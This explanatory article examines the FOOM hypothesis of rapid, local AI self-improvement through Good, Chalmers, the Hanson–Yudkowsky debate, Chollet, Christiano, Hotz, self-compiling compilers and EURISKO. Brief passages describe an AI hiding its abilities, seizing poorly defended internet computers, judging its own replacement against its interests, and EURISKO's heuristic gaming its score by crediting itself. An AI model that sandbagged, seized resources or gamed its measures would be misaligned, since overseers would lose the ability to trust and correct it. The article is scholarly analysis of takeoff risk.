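# FOOM: rapid self-improvement in AI, and the objection that computing capacity is not enough

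## What the FOOM hypothesis claims

FOOM is a name for a fast, large and local jump in the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI), caused by self-improvement. An AI that could improve its own design would produce a better AI, which would be more skilled at producing the next, and within hours, weeks or months the result would far exceed human ability. The word imitates the sound of ignition. Der Spiegel (2026) dates its use among AI researchers to 2008, but the idea is more than forty years older.

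In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints the passage in full.

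Good did not spell out why a machine that designs better than people could design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained this step in *The Singularity*. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that can improve on the best human design can also improve on itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. The argument does not establish how large each step is or how long it takes, and most of the later dispute is about those two questions.

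Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an earlier and more concrete sketch. He imagined that engineers would first build a machine with no more potential for thought than a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. The engineers would educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to describe a development far faster than any before it in science. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought it probably didn't, and he guessed 1978 as the date.

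The modern version is more specific about speed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", or "AI go FOOM". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "FOOM" meant an AI more capable than an artificial Einstein, and so far ahead of everything else that it could quickly deliver technology that people would need decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule).

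Yudkowsky's scenario also starts with a less capable machine than Good's. He coined the term "seed AI", which *Seed AI*, on the discussion site LessWrong, defines as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It would probably begin with very little intelligence. Good's explosion required a machine that already beat people at everything, but a seed AI needs only to be good enough at AI design for its improvements to lead to further improvements. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to bring the program up to that level by ordinary work, because a weaker program left to improve itself would stall almost at once.

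### Five claims in one

The hypothesis is a conjunction. It needs all of the following to be true:

1. An AI can do the work of AI design.
2. Its gains feed back into its ability to do that work, so that each AI is better at producing the next.
3. The returns to further work do not shrink so fast that the loop stops.
4. The loop is fast in calendar time.
5. It happens inside one project, which leaves the rest of the world behind.

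These can fail separately. Yudkowsky illustrates feedback with an AI that programmers ask to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and do better work on every later problem, including AI design. He contrasts this closed loop with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code. Applying the compiler to its own source code might make it 50% faster, but a second pass would add nothing, because the faster compiler still applies the same optimizations.

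Self-improvement can also level off even when each improvement helps produce the next. If one AI gains ten points of ability from a redesign, its successor gains five, and the gains keep halving, the total will never pass twenty. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expect diminishing returns at every level where an AI might improve (they list hardware, learning, code and goals), but they think several such gains together could still make it somewhat more capable than humans.

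Researchers often express the returns to research as a single number, *r*, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency doubles when a method needs half as much computing to reach the same performance. If AIs do the research, doubling their efficiency doubles the research force that the same computers can support. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above one and nothing else slows progress, and more time if *r* is below one.

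How quickly this would happen in calendar time is a separate claim, because other obstacles may well slow progress. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs running on those processors do the designing. After the first doubling the designers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Real designers would have to wait for factories and for the results of experiments. A compute bottleneck is one such limit. The computing capacity available for experiments caps the speed of research however many AI researchers there are, so a million of them sharing one data centre would spend much of their time waiting to use it.

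Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a single project would pull ahead. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics object to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". If many firms improved AI together, sold one another tools and copied one another's ideas, growth might speed up beyond anything in history without any one firm breaking away from the others.

The usual terms add these conditions one at a time. Recursive self-improvement requires only that an AI can design AI and that its gains feed back into that work. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates until machine ability is far above human ability. Its end point is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. Chalmers suggests as a measure a mind at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A hard takeoff is an intelligence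 explosion that takes hours to months, too fast for society to respond. FOOM is a hard takeoff within a single project, though LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* notes that people casually use "AI FOOM" for takeoff in general.

### Self-improvement without FOOM

In a gradual takeoff, the same rise in ability takes years or decades, with visible intermediate stages. People would live for some time alongside AIs that were better than them at some kinds of work and worse at others. LessWrong gives two reasons why self-improvement might be this slow. The learning algorithm might need more computing power than the hardware can supply, or the AI might have to learn from events in the outside world, which faster processors can't speed up.

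One can therefore accept recursive self-improvement, and even an intelligence explosion, while rejecting FOOM. Chalmers's argument allows for this. It goes from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to superintelligence. He stipulates that each step comes "soon after" the last, by which he means within decades. He thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess for the final step and mentions that some people would say days, but his argument does not depend on either estimate.

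In an even weaker sense, AI self-improvement has been happening for years. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some leading AI companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. In the article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wrote in 2026, as quoted by Der Spiegel, that self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". Both statements can be true because they refer to different kinds of self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, deliberately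 uses the wide sense. It includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, where an AI builds an entirely new system instead of altering its own files, and where the gains soon fizzle out. Evidence of recursive self-improvement in this sense is not yet evidence of FOOM.

A hard takeoff could also happen without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, ranked self-improvement as the biggest of several factors that could produce one, but observed that human intelligence had broken with the past without improving itself in this way. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects somebody to discover a new kind of AI that is closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain. He thinks getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps thirty person-years of further research or less. With so little work left, the jump would be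 sudden and local even if the AI did none of the research. Byrnes calls this foom as well, though in the standard hypothesis self-improvement is the cause.

Speed matters for catastrophic risk because it leaves people less time to notice that an AI has gone wrong and correct it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that large jumps between one model and the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AIs do. Rapid self-improvement would also turn a lead of a few months into a wide, possibly decisive, gap in ability, and the leading system's faults would then affect everybody.

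### Capacity, programs and the routes to a better AI

Computing capacity, or compute, is a machine's speed and memory, whatever program it runs. Nearly every modern computer is universal, meaning it can run any program given enough time and memory. The program determines what work the computer does, and more capacity lets it do more of that work. A laptop with the right program can play chess better than any human, but if it has only a program for adding up figures, doubling its speed will just make it add faster.

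To build today's AI systems, programmers write a learning algorithm, which then produces the program, called a model. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers process a large amount of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training a large model can occupy a data centre for months. Running the finished model on a task takes far less computing, so the hardware that trained it can then run a great many copies at once. A developer who trained a single competent AI researcher would therefore have a large staff of them within days.

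AI can be improved through more hardware, better algorithms or better data, and an AI could in principle help with all three. For hardware, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions faster chips and better chip designs. For algorithms, it lists cheaper or more effective training, changes that an AI makes to its own weights, and improvements to its "harness", the ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. An AI could also write, sort or correct the data used to train its successor. Some of these improvements would take effect much sooner than others, because a new chip has to be manufactured while a better harness can be used the same day.

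A takeoff that lasted hours or weeks would leave no time to build chip factories, so it would have to run on existing computers. A hardware overhang would therefore matter. This is a stock of computing capacity much larger than a newly found program needs, so its owners (or the program itself) can scale it up at once. Yudkowsky listed such an overhang, consisting of fast processors and a poorly defended internet, among the factors that would contribute to a hard takeoff.

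A common objection is that computing capacity is not enough to start an intelligence explosion. Computers have outpaced people at arithmetic since the first electronic models, and engineers have multiplied their speed and memory many times over since then, yet no computer has begun to redesign itself because it was large or fast. If capacity could start an explosion, the objection goes, one should have started by now, and there is no reason to expect more capacity to change that. Past failures also support the objection. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century, and that the belief in such a system had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

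No single kind of evidence addresses all five claims. Experiments that give AIs research tasks, and observations from inside AI companies, bear on whether an AI can do AI design and whether its gains lead to further gains. The historical record bears on how quickly returns shrink, and growth models can be used to calculate the effects of a given rate of shrinkage. Estimates of how much hardware a self-improving AI would need bear on speed and on whether one project could manage it alone. The oldest approach is to argue from general principles, which may not count as evidence. Hanson and Yudkowsky had little else to rely on in 2008.

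## The arguments for an explosion and the replies to them

One can at least test an argument from general principles one step at a time, and Chalmers numbered his premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of them is false. He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence:

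1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. Governments might ban the work, or the AIs might conclude that building their own replacements was against their interests.

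He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. And if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, designers who can think ahead should be able to do it faster.

For the second premise, Chalmers argues that AI will come from an "extendible method", meaning one that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not extendible, he points out, because although it creates human-level intelligence, having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not extendible either, since a more exact simulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. But ordinary programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, so an AI that came from one of them would probably soon have a more intelligent successor.

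### The proportionality thesis

The explosion comes from the third premise, which Chalmers supports by mathematical induction. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than its makers, AI₁, exceeds them by a ratio δ. If every machine in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, the series will pass any given level of intelligence. With δ at 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times human intelligence.

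The argument works only if a machine that is 10% more intelligent can design one that is 10% more intelligent again. Chalmers's general form of this assumption, which he calls a "proportionality thesis", is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first gain were 10% and each later gain were half the one before, intelligence would level off about 21% above the human starting point, well short of superintelligence.

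The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. The scale therefore has to match ordinary judgments of intelligence reasonably well, but these give little guidance about minds far above the human level. He suggests avoiding the word "intelligence" by starting with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and asking which other abilities rise with it. Skill at science might well do so, while wisdom or the ability to make peace seems less likely to. Proportionality only has to hold for one kind of system, over as many steps as superintelligence requires.

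Chalmers considers three ways the thesis could fail. Human intelligence might be near the maximum, people might fall just short of the intelligence needed to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish. He finds the first hard to believe, because evolution would have had to stop near the ceiling by coincidence. He regards diminishing returns as the most serious objection, and replies that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak support because it shows only that talent matters for invention. The thesis requires the invention itself to be a better inventor than its designer, and Turing's computer could not invent anything better than Turing could.

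A journal symposium on Chalmers's article contained 26 responses. In his reply, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions stipulate a minimum size for each step. They do, but he and McDermott disagree about whether real machines would keep taking steps at least that large.

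A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suspects that proportionality fails here because the capacity of the pupil's brain limits what any teacher can achieve. AI design may be different, but the form of Good's argument can't establish that, since the parody has the same form. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the explosion lack support.

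### One project against the world

Yudkowsky looked for reasons why the development of intelligence might jump, rather than resting his case on constant proportions. His 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* names three. In a cascade, one development makes others possible. Yudkowsky guessed that human ancestors became better at modelling one another's minds, that this improved their models of themselves, and that further improvements followed until their brains were in effect a different kind of thing from a chimpanzee's. In a cycle, a process causes more of itself, as when a neutron splits an atom and frees more neutrons. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many other problems easier.

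He added recursive self-improvement to these. An AI would need more than write access to its own code to achieve it. In *Hard Takeoff* he expected the jump to come when the AI understood how to do AI theory the way human researchers do.

The 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and continue until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Tools sometimes improve one another in a burst, but such bursts usually end quickly. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

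The closest real case to rapid self-improvement that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's project. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong start, the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

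Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. Commenters on his post *Recursion, Magic* made the same distinction using the term "reinvestable improvement", the part of a gain that goes into making still better tools. A mouse speeds up office work, but faster office work does little to produce a better mouse. This explains Engelbart's failure without ruling out FOOM, but Yudkowsky still has to show that AI research would be different.

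Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what lets one competitor get far ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it narrows when information leaks or when everyone uses the same standards. Hanson observed that the first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others. For example, an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

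Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and Hanson restated his objection in 2014, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom described a project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and reaches a "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Hanson asked how such a project could out-innovate everyone else combined, since they would also be trying to innovate. He argued that better software may help people write better software, but that this feedback works outside the project too. The project would also give up revenue it needed to grow if it hoarded its improvements.

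Hanson did not believe that some deep discovery about intelligence would make up the difference, because he thought "intelligence" was just a name for being good at many mental tasks. Each task draws on many separate modules, so improving at everything would mean improving thousands of them. He compared expecting such a discovery to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" was coming and picturing a single object that a blacksmith could forge.

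His argument assumes that feedback is nearly as strong outside the project as inside it. If only one project has an AI that can do research, that project alone has the strongest feedback while its lead lasts. The length of the lead depends on how much is left to discover. In passages quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were missing, with perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones.

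### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, went further than Hanson and argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He aimed only to show that Chollet's arguments did not work, not to make the whole case for an explosion.

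Chollet mainly objected that intelligence depends on its situation. An octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, just as a human's is for being human. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, and people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Improving only the brain would therefore be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

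Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and we don't live in one. He used a biased coin to illustrate what generality means in a world that does have patterns. A predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

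(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred flips the rule does about as well as the specialist on the specialist's own coin, and it can learn any other bias too. A human is more general still, and will notice a coin that keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Humans can also walk on the Moon, which octopuses can't, although neither species evolved there.

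Yudkowsky pointed out that people with very high IQs have nearly the same brain as everybody else. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. We can therefore learn little about the best possible mind from the best human. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it was far better than any person.

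Go is a favourable case, however, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and play an enormous number of games in three days. But questions in biology or chip design often require physical experiments. Yudkowsky answered that a mind may need some experience without needing very much of it, or decades to get it. This is logically correct, but it doesn't establish how much experience a mind would need.

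Chollet also objected that recursive improvement is already common and does not lead to an explosion. Factory robots help make better factory robots, empires use their armies to gain the resources for larger ones, and scientists build instruments that advance science. Bottlenecks and counter-reactions slow all of these processes. He argued that scientific progress has been roughly linear.

Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown exponentially, so people must have found ways around the bottlenecks. He added that feedback loops differ enormously in speed. Investment and a fission bomb are both positive feedback loops, so the slowness of one doesn't show that another will be slow. He broadly agreed that science had recently made only linear progress, but he blamed human bureaucracies, whose failings he did not expect in a single unified agent. This part of his reply is weak, because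 an AI will face the same difficulty if progress is linear due to each discovery being harder than the last.

They also disagreed about whether human brains hold AI research back. Chollet wrote that they had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster but had less computing power for each experiment. He guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold, whereas giving today's researchers processors a thousand times as fast would speed it up fivefold at most. Someone who expected a compute bottleneck would predict a larger gain from the faster processors.

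### Mediocre self-improvers first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, accepts much more of Yudkowsky's view than Chollet does. He expects AIs that improve AI to lead to runaway growth, but he thinks it will probably build up gradually. World output now takes about 25 years to double. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicts that it will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

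His main reason is that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first and is usually already useful. So an AI that helps human researchers a little should come before one that is mediocre at self-improvement, which should come before one that is great at it. Each stage would speed up the next, and people would see growth accelerate well before it became extreme.

Yudkowsky granted that the mediocre version would come first, but asked whether it would be five years earlier or five days. He compared the threshold with that of a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the input determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out after about a thousand neutrons for every one that started it. If each leads to 1.001, their number grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations and keeps rising. The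 comparison does not show how fast an AI would improve, though, because at 1.001 each generation is only 0.1% larger than the last. A bomb explodes quickly because a generation of neutrons takes a tiny fraction of a second, and a generation of AI research may take much longer.

He also appealed to human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for engineering ability, so easy improvements in it could go unmade for millions of years. AI companies, he argued, want useful machines and would not overlook a simple change that made their product ten times better. This reply considerably weakens the analogy, although a company can only make changes it has thought of.

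Even gradual progress might look sudden from outside. Yudkowsky expected regulators to delay useful AI products, so the middle stages would hardly show up in economic output. He also thought a capable AI might hide its abilities until it no longer had to. If so, Christiano's test could fail even though the underlying progress had been smooth.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried for some time to find a prediction they disagreed on. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems first reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad in 2025, but skill at olympiad problems is weak evidence of how fast a takeoff would be. After the debate between the two, forecasters on the website Metaculus still gave Christiano's prediction a 69% chance, about four points less than before.

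*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* mostly sides with Christiano. AI research uses both human and machine labour, and coding models already do some of the work. A sudden jump would require a long period in which better AI hardly helped, followed by an abrupt change. Such changes have happened in the history of technology, but someone who predicts that one is about to happen needs specific evidence for it.

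### What Yudkowsky stopped arguing

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that he now preferred to talk about "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimization. Self-improvement was only one input to that growth, and AlphaGo Zero had gained ability very fast without being anything like a seed AI.

In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated the programmer George Hotz. Hotz accepted that an AI could improve itself, but he considered it an extraordinary claim that one could "go critical" inside a server farm and kill everybody. Yudkowsky replied that killing everybody would require only a large enough gap in ability between AIs and people, not such rapid improvement. When Hotz asked about AIs that rewrite their own source code, Yudkowsky said he no longer brought them up because people found the idea hard to believe and his argument did not need it.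 He still thought that systems like today's language models would probably become able to rewrite themselves, and he objected when Hotz took him to have given up on FOOM.

His case for danger no longer requires a fast takeoff, so evidence against FOOM does not refute it. Accepting his case also gives no new reason to believe in FOOM.

Hotz set out his alternative the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), which he published under the name geohot. He estimated that all the world's machines could perform 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations per second) and all human brains 160,000. The machines would need 16 doublings to catch up, which would take 64 years at one doubling every four years. He expected the economy to eventually double every two years, which he thought "sounds awesome". But the calculation holds the growth rate of computing fixed, and in an intelligence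 explosion AIs would raise it. His other argument, which does not depend on those figures, is that some searches are hard for any intelligence. Hotz does not expect a superintelligence to break modern encryption, and he thinks designing working nanotechnology at the first attempt may be hard in the same way.

### Whose predictions held up

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many predictions about the road to advanced AI, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores them some fifteen years later. For each question, the reviewer asks which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. The review covers only questions on which strong evidence had already arrived, so it leaves out FOOM itself.

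Yudkowsky did better on two of them. Hanson had high hopes for Cyc, a project to write down the world's common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing, and modern AI makes no use of it. Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that simulations of scanned human brains would arrive before AI programmed by people, but brain simulations looked as distant in 2023 as they had in 2008.

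Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky about computing capacity. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and suggested that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could probably run a mind about as intelligent as a human. Hanson thought that AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program, started the deep learning boom largely by running a big neural network on graphics processors. From then until 2020, the computation developers used for training doubled about every six months. One commenter replied that better methods have since let some models match predecessors ten times their size with a tenth of the training computation, which is more like what Yudkowsky expected. Even these models need far more hardware than the desktops he had in mind.

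Hanson also predicted more accurately whether AI projects would be able to use one another's work. Yudkowsky saw many incompatible designs in 2008 and expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for cars and other technologies. Most of the field settled on a single type of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. The reviewer also sides with Hanson on whether AIs can share what they have learned, because developers routinely build new systems on top of existing models. A commenter disagrees, arguing that two language models can train on each other's outputs but have no good way to exchange their internal representations, and that developers throw away a surprising amount and retrain from scratch.

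The reviewer found no clear winner on accumulated human knowledge. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge without using any of it. Hanson considered this weak evidence because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge. Language models, the most general systems, learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better.

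The reviewer gives Hanson a slight lead overall. Another commenter credits Yudkowsky with being right that very general AI might come soon, and Hanson with being right about the importance of computing, huge investments and large projects that sell their output to the world. Hanson's successes are stronger evidence against an AI that could rapidly improve itself alone on a computer in a basement than against one that could do so inside a company rich enough to own the data centres.

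## Does computing capacity make a machine improve itself?

Hardware has mattered more to AI than Yudkowsky expected in 2008, but that does not mean that enough of it would start an intelligence explosion. According to the capacity objection, it would not. The full argument has four steps:

1. If computing capacity were enough to make a machine improve itself, the machines with the most capacity would be doing so.
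2. Computers have had enormous capacity for decades, and none has begun to improve itself because of it.
3. So computing capacity is not enough to make a machine improve itself.
4. So there will be no intelligence explosion.

One can reach step 3 without relying on the record of past computers, because extra speed does not change what a program does. A payroll program on a machine a trillion times faster would calculate everyone's wages almost at once and then wait for the next month's data. This matters because steps 1 and 2 leave open the possibility that every computer so far has been too small to improve itself, just as a piece of uranium below the critical mass does not explode.

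Whether extra computing capacity helps depends on the program. Some programs produce better results when they have more time because they search through possibilities or learn from examples. *The Curve of Capability*, a LessWrong post, gives chess and Go as examples. Each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of rating points to a chess program. But the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some played no better on a faster processor. That changed in the late 2000s with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations and so can use more computing power.

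Step 3 therefore holds, but capacity can be necessary without being sufficient, as fuel is for a car. Showing that capacity is unnecessary would require an example of a small machine that improves itself, and the objection includes none. Such an example would also weaken the case against FOOM, because if self-improvement needed hardly any capacity, anyone with an old desktop computer might be able to start it.

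Step 4 does not follow. Step 3 implies only that adding capacity to a program like the payroll program will not cause an explosion. To conclude that nothing will cause one, the critic must add that nobody will find a program able to use the capacity to improve itself. That is a claim about software, so we can learn little about it from the growth of hardware and more from the record of programs that worked on themselves.

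### A compiler that compiles itself

The simplest of these programs is the optimizing compiler, which gets faster the first time it compiles itself but not after that. *Recursion, Magic* attributes this to the compiler's job, which is to make a program run faster or use less memory without changing what the program does. The compiler therefore cannot give itself a better way of choosing optimizations.

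Yudkowsky noticed an exception: a compiler with so many possible optimizations to try that it always runs out of time and applies whatever it has found so far. A faster version would find more of them before the deadline, so its next version would be faster still. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and the gain levels off at 25%.

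The limit comes from a simple equation. Let *k* be the speed-up that the original compiler finds in the time allowed, and assume, as Yudkowsky did while calling it unrealistic, that a compiler which gets more done finds proportionately more. The final speed-up *s* must then satisfy

*s* = *k*(1 + *s*), which gives *s* = *k* / (1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.2, *s* is 0.25. With *k* at 0.5, the compiler would end up twice as fast as it started, and with *k* at 0.9, ten times as fast. If *k* is 1 or more, the speedup has no limit. Applying the compiler to itself therefore doesn't guarantee a large speedup, because the result depends on how much of each gain goes into producing the next one. The equation probably overestimates the speedup, since the easiest optimizations tend to come first.

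More computing capacity would not let an optimizing compiler keep improving itself. On a much faster machine, the compiler would finish searching its list of optimizations and then have nothing left to find, because it cannot add to the list. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic* mentions compilers that collect data from real runs of a program and use it to choose better optimizations. The gains are useful but modest, because the data only helps the compiler choose among methods it already has.

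In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky compares the self-compiling compiler to someone who buys a single bond. If an investor puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the investment grows by about 4% a year, to roughly $220,000 after twenty years, whereas an investor who spends all the interest gets the same $5,000 every year.

Yudkowsky also put the difference in mathematical terms, in a comment addressed to Hanson. Ordinary progress has the form *y* = *F*(*t*), where ability *y* rises with time *t* because of work done from outside. Adding recursion turns this into

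d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*)

so that the present level of ability sets the speed of improvement. He added that such a process can still stall "for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded, and that most AIs would not take off. Somebody replied that it is an open question which AIs would obey the second equation. The reply also noted that if recursion is a matter of having the right equation, it makes no sense to say that Engelbart's tools were "not recursive enough". This is a fair criticism of the wording. The compiler's *k* expresses Yudkowsky's point better, because it is a matter of degree.

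### EURISKO

Unlike a compiler, EURISKO could change its own methods. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived the program in 1976 and developed it over the next six years. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalize it". Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts. A heuristic that could revise a concept could therefore also revise a heuristic, including one whose job was to revise heuristics.

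EURISKO once tried to generalize a rule by changing "and" to "or" in the test that decided when the rule might be relevant. The new rule passed this test much more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One that it kept was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This was self-improvement in a fairly strong sense, because the program had learned something about how to change itself.

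EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of Traveller, a game of space warfare in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and EURISKO used about 1,300 hours of computing time to design fleets and simulate battles between them. Most human players brought about twenty large ships, each with one huge weapon. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile launchers. It won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

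Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. He had checked the program's work every morning, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. Much of what EURISKO discovered was also of little use outside the game. For example, under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough.

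EURISKO's changes to itself had mixed results. When it modified the code that controlled its own operation, it always introduced bugs. It found a faster way to test whether two items were equal and used it throughout its code, which occasionally helped but more often caused errors. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat's team found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. They had to put part of the program where the heuristics could not alter it. A self-improving program needs some way to measure improvement, and it may be easier for the program to raise its score directly than to improve.

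Yudkowsky and Hall both write that EURISKO stalled, but Lenat's 1983 paper is optimistic and does not report this. The paper does say that in about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. It also produced eleven valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory, which was a warning sign.

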